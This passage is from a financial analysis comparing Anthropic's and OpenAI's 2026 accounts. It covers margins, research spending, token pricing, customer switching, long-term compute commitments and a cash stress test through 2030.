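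The cost of share-based pay will grow. At the end of September, Anthropic had promised employees shares worth $32.3 billion that it had not yet recorded as an expense. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, almost twice the present amount, before any new awards. An analyst should either subtract this cost from profit or allow for a growing number of shares, since doing both would count it twice. The second method raised Anthropic's required revenue to $745 billion in the earlier calculation.

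### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company beat its own 2025 revenue target by about $3 billion but spent more than two and a half times what it took in. Zitron breaks down the spending using figures from the audited accounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
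| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

According to the accounts, OpenAI's direct cost of delivering its product is 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Dubach repeated a claim that it is roughly $5. Research is by far the largest expense and exceeded revenue in both years. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, which includes a large accounting charge similar to Anthropic's.

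A direct cost of 57 cents per dollar of revenue implies a gross margin of 43%, higher than Epoch's estimate of about a third for the year. The treatment of free users and Microsoft could explain the difference. Epoch thinks OpenAI recorded the compute for free users as marketing, at least in early 2025. Counting that compute, about $4 billion, as a direct cost would lower the margin to 12%. If the direct cost also includes Microsoft's 20% share of revenue, which Epoch left out, removing it would raise the margin to 32%. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so the close match with Epoch's estimate may be partly luck.

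OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, while revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% (Dina). If OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay, as Anthropic's does, its full loss was larger.

Those figures imply that OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter and its costs by about 25%. At those growth rates, OpenAI would break even after four more quarters, but it would need revenue of almost $50 billion a quarter by then, three times what Anthropic earns now. One good quarter, helped by new models and price cuts, is very little evidence that OpenAI can keep growing that fast.

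### Why the two companies' results differ

ChatGPT's free users account for only part of the difference, though people often attribute it to them. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference compute on free users in 2025, or about $4 billion, which is a fifth of the year's operating loss. Some of these users later subscribe or bring in advertising revenue.

PitchBook estimated that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's sales, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so heavier use raises both its revenue and its costs. When a ChatGPT subscriber on a fixed fee uses more tokens, OpenAI's costs rise but its revenue does not.

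But Anthropic already focused on businesses in 2025, and it lost more than $1.70 for every dollar of sales that year, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI. The companies' results diverged in 2026 because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were less than five times as high. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period.

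OpenAI also spends more than Anthropic. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, compared with Anthropic's $14.5 billion. Even if it had matched Anthropic's revenue at the same cost, it would have lost $3.9 billion. Research is probably the main reason, since OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than Anthropic appears to have spent on everything. That spending could pay off if it produces better models, but OpenAI has less revenue from which to recover it.

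Anthropic's success doesn't prove that frontier models are profitable in general. Some of its gains came from customers who might otherwise have used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could win them back with a new model. The industry as a whole is still losing money, because the leading company earns a small profit while the second loses $11 billion a quarter.

### Investment or running cost

A cloud provider can use a server for five or six years, while GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model for four months. If a $6 billion data centre lasts six years, its owner has to recover $83 million a month, compared with $1 billion a month for a model that costs the same and sells for six months.

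Some of the research behind a model stays useful after a successor replaces it. Developers reuse data, software and experimental results, including failures. Sevilla and colleagues expect the work behind GPT-5 to help with GPT-6. But customers pay for the finished model, so the reusable knowledge earns money only if the company spends more on training the next one.

Anthropic and OpenAI record research as an expense immediately, whereas cloud providers spread the cost of a server over its life. This makes the AI companies' reported profits lower than they would be under the cloud providers' method while research spending is growing, but the two methods would give the same profit once spending levelled off. If Anthropic's inference margin is 85%, its research compute cost about $3.8 billion in the second quarter and $7.3 billion in the third. Spreading each quarter's spending evenly over that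 quarter and the next would reduce the third-quarter cost to $5.6 billion and raise Anthropic's operating margin after share-based pay from 8% to about 18%.

For someone valuing the company, most training is closer to a running cost than an investment. A mature AI company could stop increasing its training budget, as Amodei expects, but it could not stop training without losing its lead over open-weight models, which are only about four months behind. Only spending that wins additional business, rather than replacing aging models, is an investment in growth.

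Damodaran's forecast of a 27.5% operating margin requires research compute to take a much smaller share of revenue. It took about 43% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If nothing else changed, that share would have to fall to about 24% for the margin to rise from 8% to 27.5%. Cheaper long-term compute could provide up to half of the improvement, if short-term capacity really costs 50% more. The rest would have to come from sales growing faster than research spending, as they did in the first half of 2026 but not in the third quarter.

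## Whether customers stay and prices hold

Anthropic can spend a smaller share of its revenue on research only if sales keep growing, which requires customers to keep buying its models at prices well above the cost of serving them. Cloud customers reliably stay and pay such prices because switching providers takes so much work. There is less evidence that AI customers are loyal, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices while competing for the same business.

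### The price of an ability and the price of the best model

People who disagree about whether AI prices are collapsing or holding up often mean different prices. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the price of a fixed ability, such as reaching a certain score on a science exam, falls about 13-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues found an even steeper drop for models about as good as the original GPT-4, the cheapest of which cost about a thousandth as much after two years.

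The price of the best available model shows no such trend. Throughout 2025, customers on the marketplace OpenRouter kept paying roughly $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens because they moved to better models as old ones got cheaper. Anthropic's list prices show both patterns. The 2026 prices in the table come from Sacra.

| Anthropic model | Released | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
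|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | $2 | $10 |

The price of Anthropic's most capable generally available model fell by two thirds in 2025, then doubled when the company introduced the Fable models. Opus 5.5 is far better than Opus 4 and costs about a quarter as much.

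AI companies rarely change the price of a closed model after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones, which many companies compete to host. Anthropic's recent price cuts came mostly with new models, so customers had to upgrade to benefit, which they usually do quickly.

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set prices without gaining market share, since a customer needs only a good enough alternative to bargain with. Closed models' prices barely moved in 2025 despite this cheaper competition, which is evidence against his argument. The price cuts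 in 2026 fit it better, but ordinary competition between Anthropic and OpenAI could also explain them. OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article.

### What customers pay for finished work

Customers care about the cost of a finished task, which can fall faster than the price per token. Opus 5.5's list price is 20% lower than Opus 5's, but the model cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

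Caching may explain the difference. An agent sends the model the same files and instructions at every step, so the AI company stores the processed text and charges much less for reading it again. CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of an unnamed broker's research, reports that Anthropic cut this charge by 60% in September. Suppose half of a $10 bill is for cached text. That half falls from $5 to $2 and the other half from $5 to $4, so the task costs $6, a saving of 40%. A better model may also finish in fewer steps, lowering the cost further.

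Kharazian (2026), an economist at the business payments company Ramp, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21% in October, while their AI spending rose 1.65%. Their token use must have risen by nearly 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar short-run response to lower prices, with a 1% cut increasing use by slightly more than 1%.

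If demand responds that way, a price cut leaves revenue almost unchanged, but the company has to serve many more tokens. Suppose it has $100 of sales and $30 of serving costs. If the price falls 21% and use rises 29%, sales are $102 and serving costs are $39, so the gross margin drops from 70% to 62%. The company keeps its old margin only if the cost of serving a token also falls 21%. However, one month of data is weak evidence of how demand responds to price. The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models, and use was already growing for other reasons.

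Kharazian also found that the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they have the most to gain from a model that makes fewer mistakes. Customer service grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects that work to go to cheaper, faster models.

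### Who won the new spending in the third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's revenue rose about 50%. The dollar amounts point to something milder than customers leaving Anthropic for OpenAI, which the growth rates alone could suggest.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
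| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Revenue Anthropic added | — | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Revenue OpenAI added | — | $1.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 45% | 63% | 63% |

Anthropic kept its share of combined Anthropic and OpenAI revenue. It accounted for 87% of the two companies' new revenue in the second quarter and 62% in the third, so OpenAI's gains came mostly from new spending. Together they added more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, so overall demand for frontier AI was probably not weakening. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's revenue includes more consumer subscriptions and excludes part of what customers pay through partners.

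Anthropic's slowdown looks sharper in monthly figures. Its run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month. Its third-quarter revenue implies growth of only about 4% a month in August and September. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, concluded from an earlier set of figures that the company barely grew from July to September.

Analysts have offered several explanations, which have very different implications for customer loyalty:

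| Explanation | Evidence | Implication for loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had better models | Users disliked several Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them | New work goes to whichever model is best |
| Anthropic lacked compute | It spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity | Customers it could not serve may have tried a competitor |
| Customers chose cheaper or in-house models | Meta and Microsoft used more of their own tools, and Chinese open models competed on price | Large customers have alternatives |
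| Customers objected to Fable's data rules | Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus | Some customers refuse the best model if they dislike its terms |
| Anthropic cut prices | The cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million | Customers can stay and still pay less |
| Customers were on holiday | AI use falls during the December holidays | None |

The evidence on Opus, Astra and Fable comes from Mowshowitz, and the report about Meta and Microsoft comes from Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), a Chinese business article. Huxiu adds that Anthropic deliberately limited sales to customers who were copying its models. Those lost sales also aren't evidence of how loyal ordinary customers are.

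Summer holidays probably explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. SaaStr calculated that the company would have needed another $1.44 billion of revenue, about 8% of the quarter's sales, to match the second quarter's increase. The December holidays reduce AI use by about 20% for two weeks, or 3% of a quarter's use, so the summer effect would have to be more than twice as large to explain the shortfall.

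Lower prices explain more of the shortfall, though at most about two fifths of it. SaaStr reports that Kharazian considers them the main cause, but if Anthropic had kept its old prices and sold just as much, revenue would still have risen by only $6.0 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the previous quarter.

Better models at OpenAI and a shortage of compute at Anthropic fit the evidence best, since either could help OpenAI while holding Anthropic back. The shares of businesses paying each company also moved as we would expect if the companies' models were competing. In September, the share of Ramp businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points and the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25. In October, after Anthropic released a new model and cut prices, its share rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's stayed flat.

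Customers moved much more on OpenRouter, where CFi.CN reports that Anthropic's share of use rose from 13.3% to 34.8% after the price cuts. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily, so other customers are probably more loyal. Still, a company that gains customers this quickly by cutting prices could lose them just as quickly when a competitor does the same.

The fourth quarter will be a better test because Anthropic's prices are lower and its newest models are more popular. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that the company still expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. Sacra estimated the run rate at $80 billion at the end of October, so it would have to grow 17% a month to reach that target. Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% in October. They may not be typical of Anthropic's customers, but the gap between the two growth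 rates is large enough to make the target doubtful.

### A few very large customers

Most of the 1,900 customers that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude reached that level after February 2026. Anthropic counted about a dozen in early 2024 and more than 500 in February 2026, and there were more than 1,000 by April, according to Morningstar. Fried reports that 250 customers now spend at least $10 million.

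About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. Most spent much less than that, because the largest accounts raise the average.

Growth in spending by Anthropic's five largest customers seems to have slowed sharply. According to Sacra, they accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose about 6% in the third, from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, while other customers' spending rose more than 60%. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, but it fits Huxiu's report that Meta and Microsoft were using more of their own tools, even if they are not both among the five.

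In Ramp's data, spending by the top 1% of businesses also fell, from $9,873 per employee in July to $9,568 in September, before reaching a new high of about $10,200 in October. The median business spent about $16 per employee. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Replacing one heavy spender would take about 600 median businesses of the same size, so an AI company can sign up thousands of new customers and still miss its revenue target if a few large ones cut back.

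Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% mostly measures how fast the remaining customers' spending is growing, though it is often taken as evidence of loyalty. For example, a company might have 100 customers who each spent $1 million last year. If 40 leave and the other 60 now spend $15 million each, revenue from the original group rises from $100 million to $900 million. Retention is then 900%, even though 40% of the customers have left.

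The figure can also be high when customers are moving work elsewhere. If a company that spent its whole $1 million AI budget on Claude now has $18 million and splits it equally between Claude and OpenAI, its spending on Claude has still risen ninefold. To measure loyalty, investors need to know how many customers from each year are still buying, and what share of their AI budgets Anthropic receives. They can't work out either from the 900% figure because it combines all customers.

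### Research on switching

In *Demand for LLMs*, Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, studied daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. He checked whether use of other models fell after three releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced older versions of Sonnet, while two Gemini models became popular without an obvious fall in the use of any competitor.

Customers also stayed with Sonnet when a cheaper model did better on a well-known coding benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 72.9% of the problems and cost $1.25 per million input tokens. Sonnet solved 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost $3, yet developers used it more. They may have valued qualities that the benchmark missed, or their coding tools may have worked better with Sonnet. A free, restricted version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new at the time, so many developers had not yet been able to use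 it fully.

Fradkin had no comparison group, so a competitor could have lost customers to Sonnet while gaining others from the market's growth. The later study he wrote with Demirer and others covers a longer period and shows much less stability. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and its models were the most popular for programming until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

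Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft Azure. The share of companies using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies used a single model for more than 90% of their work. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. However, Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models and did not yet offer Anthropic's, so a company that used both suppliers could appear in the data to rely on one.

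Ramp's more recent data show that using several suppliers is common. In October 2026, 56.8% of its businesses paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of the businesses that paid for AI and almost two thirds of those that paid Anthropic. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that Ramp counts any payment in a month, so a single subscription counts as much as a million-dollar account. Ramp's customers are also unusually likely to be start-ups and technology companies.

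Surveys find that few businesses replace their supplier outright. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of business teams changed AI provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. The paper concludes that businesses add suppliers rather than replace them. The survey figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic and benefits if investors think Anthropic's customers are loyal.

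Low switching did not protect OpenAI's share of the market. In estimates the paper cites, OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A company with half of a market can keep all its sales and still fall to 25% if the market doubles and all the new spending goes elsewhere. A frontier AI company needs to win new work as well as keep its existing customers, because its valuation depends mostly on revenue it doesn't earn yet.

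### What could make leaving harder

Agents give AI companies more ways to keep customers than model access alone did. Claude can store a customer's project files, memories of earlier work and reusable instructions called Skills. Customers who switch can take much of this text with them, but they then have to check that the new agent behaves the same way, which can take longer than copying the files.

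Customers may find it harder to leave an AI company that also runs their agents. Sacra describes one such service, Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic provides the environment where an agent runs, remembers its progress and uses other software. Customers pay 8 cents for each hour an agent is active, plus the usual token charges. The service resembles the managed databases that make AWS hard to leave, because a customer who switches has to rebuild the surrounding system as well as change the model. It is still in a test phase, and there is no evidence yet that it keeps customers.

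Security and legal reviews can also slow a move to a new supplier. A bank may need months to review how the supplier stores its data, especially if agents can read confidential files. But these reviews can also lead customers to refuse new products from their current supplier, as some did with Fable. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) lists data restrictions, along with performance and price, among the reasons businesses move between AI companies.

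Contracts have done little so far to keep customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Harrison Rolfes, a Morningstar analyst, described Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but "not necessarily contractual".

### What makes leaving easier

The cloud marketplaces that bring Anthropic nearly half of its revenue also make its customers easier to lose. A business that buys Claude through Amazon or Microsoft already has an approved supplier, a contract and a way to pay. It can often try a competing model on the same platform without moving its data, so it may become more loyal to the cloud provider than to Anthropic.

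A customer can also move most of its work to cheaper models without closing its account. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites tests of RouteLLM, a program that divides requests between cheap and expensive models. RouteLLM cut costs by 85% on one set of test questions and 45% on another while largely preserving quality. A business that used such a system would remain a customer of its frontier supplier but buy much less from it.

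A customer who changes models in the middle of a task loses the discount for cached text, but the extra charge is small. Loading 200,000 tokens of files and instructions into a new model at Opus 5.5's price costs 80 cents. Testing the new model costs much more, though AI agents can now do part of that work.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Claude and could save 20% by switching to a competitor. If adapting and testing its software costs $200,000 in engineers' time, the switch pays for itself after a year. By then Anthropic may have a better or cheaper model, so many companies would rather wait. That would explain why so many customers upgrade with the same supplier. If coding agents cut the cost of switching to $20,000, the switch pays for itself in about five weeks, and companies have much less reason to wait.

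Customers that compete with their AI supplier have another reason to leave. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. The coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Against this risk, Anthropic can sell more products by entering its customers' markets.

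### AI customers compared with cloud customers

AI companies are still far from meeting the cloud's condition that customers rarely leave.

| | Cloud providers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Customers changing provider in a year | Fewer than 1% | About 11% of business teams |
| Use of a second supplier | Large customers often have one, but keep most spending with the first | At least half of Ramp's AI buyers pay both Anthropic and OpenAI |
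| Contracted future revenue | About three years of sales at AWS | Less than eleven weeks of sales at Anthropic |
| Work involved in leaving | Moving data and rewriting software | Adapting instructions and connections, then testing the new model |
| Recent prices | Some services rose and others fell in the UK in 2025 | Average price paid by Ramp's customers fell 21% in one month |

The figures for changing provider are not exactly comparable, because one counts customers and the other counts teams in a survey, but a tenfold difference is too large to dismiss. AI customers mostly stay because they like the models or expect their supplier to catch up soon, while many cloud customers stay because moving would be expensive, even if they preferred a competitor. Anthropic argues that its models will become so important to customers' operations that they won't switch, but Damodaran notes that this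 has not yet been fully tested.

Anthropic needs revenue to rise at least 25% a year for a decade to justify its offering price. If customers who supply 1% of revenue leave each year, sales to everyone else, including new customers, have to rise at least 26% a year, or at least 40% if the customers who leave supply 11%.

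## What happens if revenue falls short of the computing commitments

Anthropic is locked into contracts with most of its suppliers, while its customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent compute under agreements they sign years ahead, and they owe much of that rent even if customers don't use the capacity. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud own their data centres. They take a similar risk when they build one, but they have other customers and businesses to fall back on.

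### What the companies have promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* took its figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which covered six partners. Tully added up the service agreements and equipment leases in the published version and got $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel.

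Anthropic then gave a total for all its purchase commitments and leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it was $895.4 billion on November 2. Eight days later it was $900.9 billion. Anthropic was signing contracts quickly. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first two versions of the prospectus.

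| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU chips, through the chip company Broadcom | about $161 billion | Five-year leases |
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, with some exceptions |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Capacity through 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, with some exceptions |

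Parekh reports the chip leases, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports the SpaceX contracts. The other two figures come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. Radar Digital notes that $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or getting permits, or is in contracts that can end early. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

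*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the rough schedule from the prospectus. The yearly averages below come from that schedule.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

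Anthropic's computing payments next year are slightly more than its current annualized revenue of $68 billion. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the following twelve months. According to Kahn, the company is trying to narrow that gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

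Anthropic's revenue must grow faster to cover its computing commitments than to justify its offering price. If revenue grew 25% a year, the lowest rate that could justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, it would average about $128 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Compute payments would take $117 billion of that each year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's other costs, excluding share-based pay and matched donations, were 27% of revenue. If they fall to 25%, revenue would have to grow by about a third each year to cover both these costs and the compute payments over that period.

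OpenAI plans to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030. Because this is a spending plan rather than a list of signed contracts, it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's total. The contracts behind the plan include an October 2025 commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

### Why the commitments act like debt

A company records a loan as debt because it has already received the money. Under a contract for future compute, neither side has delivered anything yet, so the company leaves the contract out of its accounts and records each bill as the compute arrives. A long equipment lease goes on the balance sheet, but only once the equipment is ready to use. The commitments therefore barely show in Anthropic's accounts, though Damodaran thinks they expose the company to the risk of default.

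For shareholders, a contract that Anthropic can't cancel is much like a loan, because suppliers get paid before shareholders do and the amount owed doesn't fall when sales do. Much of the $900.9 billion is due far in the future, so it is equivalent to owing about $570 billion today, assuming an 8% interest rate and payments spread evenly within each period.

Unlike a loan repayment, though, each payment buys Anthropic computing capacity, so the contract hurts it only if that capacity is worth less than the price. Suppose Anthropic owes $100 for capacity that other companies would rent for $60. If it can't use the capacity but can rent it to them, it loses $40 rather than $100. But the market price of compute is most likely to fall when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Anthropic would have capacity to spare.

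### Buying compute before the customers arrive

Anthropic usually has to secure compute 12 to 18 months before using it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). In his February interview with Patel, Amodei described how this lead time makes it hard to decide how much to order. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $1 trillion within two years, and Anthropic would need to order compute to match.

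If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same would happen if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold. He therefore settled for enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

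Patel thought this caution conflicted with Amodei's prediction that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within a few years. He argued that people earn something like $50 trillion a year in wages, so a company that expected such an AI should buy every chip it could get. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five. A company that expects very powerful AI can still go bankrupt if it pays for computing capacity two years too early.

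A standard formula for ordering stock helps explain how cautious a company should be:

chance that demand stays within the order = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of an idle unit)

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 under a long contract and brings in $2. If the company can't get more compute later, it loses $1 of profit on each unit it is short and $1 on each unit that sits idle, so it should order enough to cover demand in half of the cases it forecasts. If it can rent extra compute at the last minute for $1.50, each unit it is short reduces profit by only 50 cents. The best order then covers demand in one case out of three, and the company rents the rest when it needs it.

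Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Under the formula, an order that small makes sense only if an idle unit of compute costs the company nine times as much as a unit it lacks. That could be reasonable if too many idle units would bankrupt the company. He probably meant only that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills even if growth is that slow. A company with good margins can order more compute than a pessimistic forecast justifies and still survive if that forecast comes true. For example, if compute costs half of planned revenue and other costs are a quarter of actual revenue, sales can fall a third short of the plan before the company starts losing money.

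Amodei told Patel that when demand is lower than expected, an AI company can use the spare compute for research, so it trains stronger models but makes a loss. When demand is higher than expected, customers use more of the compute, so the company makes a profit but has less left for research. In his view, whether a company makes a profit or a loss depends mostly on whether it underestimated or overestimated demand.

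Anthropic underestimated how much compute it would need in 2026. By the third quarter, half of its compute spending went to the expensive short-term capacity that cut its margin. Without that capacity, it would have had only $4.9 billion of compute, down from $5.6 billion in the previous quarter, while revenue was growing 47%. It would have had to turn customers away or cut its research sharply.

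If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under long contracts, as assumed earlier, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra for the quarter. In return, it could have let the short-term contracts expire if growth had stopped. A long contract for the same capacity would have kept costing $3.3 billion a quarter for years.

### A stress test

Whether Anthropic could survive a shortfall depends mainly on its cash. Reports of its balance in mid-2026 range from Damodaran's $114 billion to Parekh's $131.7 billion, perhaps because they count short-term investments differently. The share offering then brought in $91.6 billion, including extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy, and seven suppliers paid $26.0 billion for non-voting stock, according to Anthropic (2026). The total is $232 billion to $249 billion before fees.

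The test covers the four years to September 2030 and uses these assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $230 billion | The low end of the range, rounded down |
| Compute payments | $71 billion in the first year, then $117 billion a year | The prospectus, with payments spread evenly after the first year |
| Other cash costs | 25% of revenue | Slightly below the third quarter's 27% |
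| Planned revenue | $115 billion, $175 billion, $240 billion and $300 billion | Consistent with investors' forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 |
| Revenue if growth stops | $80 billion a year | Sacra's estimate of the run rate at the end of October |
| Everything else | Zero | No new shares or loans, no interest or tax, no extra compute, no cancelled contracts |

If growth comes a year late, revenue is $80 billion in the first year and then follows the plan. The results are the cash Anthropic would have at the end of each September.

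| Case | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meets the plan | $246 billion | $260 billion | $322 billion | $430 billion |
| Growth comes a year late | $219 billion | $188 billion | $202 billion | $265 billion |
| Revenue stops growing | $219 billion | $162 billion | $105 billion | $48 billion |

Anthropic would easily survive a one-year delay, as Amodei said he intended. He described a company that ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, and Anthropic has ordered roughly a tenth of that. Even if revenue stops growing, Anthropic can pay its bills until the end of the decade. Without the money it raised in November, its cash in the third case would run out in the middle of 2029.

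Revenue could also fall, for instance in a price war. If it dropped to $50 billion a year from the second year onward, Anthropic would run out of cash in the summer of 2030. The estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments without a fixed price could matter as much. If they all came due, spread evenly through the end of 2030, and revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would run out of cash in the summer of 2029. With the same payments but growth delayed by a year, its cash would fall to about $88 billion before recovering.

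The test overstates the risk by assuming that Anthropic cancels nothing and finds no other use for idle capacity. But it also assumes that the company signs no more contracts, which makes the risk look smaller than it is, since Anthropic added more than $5 billion of commitments in eight days in November. The company would almost certainly need more compute than it has ordered so far to reach $300 billion of revenue. A company that keeps ordering for the next stage of growth can face the same danger every year, with larger payments each time.

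Surviving is also a much lower standard than justifying the share price. A company with flat revenue of $80 billion would be worth about $350 billion at a 30% after-tax margin and 14.4 times profit, and Anthropic wouldn't earn that margin while paying for compute it didn't need. Shareholders who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would lose most of their money years before suppliers had reason to worry about being paid. Selling more shares, which Damodaran expects Anthropic to argue it can always do, would help least in this case because the share price would have collapsed.

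OpenAI has much less room for error. Its $600 billion plan averages $120 billion a year over five years, similar to Anthropic's payments from late 2027, but OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue was only $40 billion. Projections that EconoTimes describes as unverified show OpenAI using $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $20 billion it is trying to raise would cover about six months at that rate. The $122 billion round in March gives it more time, but unlike Anthropic, it needs investors' money even if revenue meets the plan.

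### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money AI companies spend on compute comes from the companies selling it. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that $20 billion of Amazon's investment depends on milestones. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that large cloud providers supplied $15 billion of Anthropic's May funding round. The suppliers that bought stock in November were Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC.

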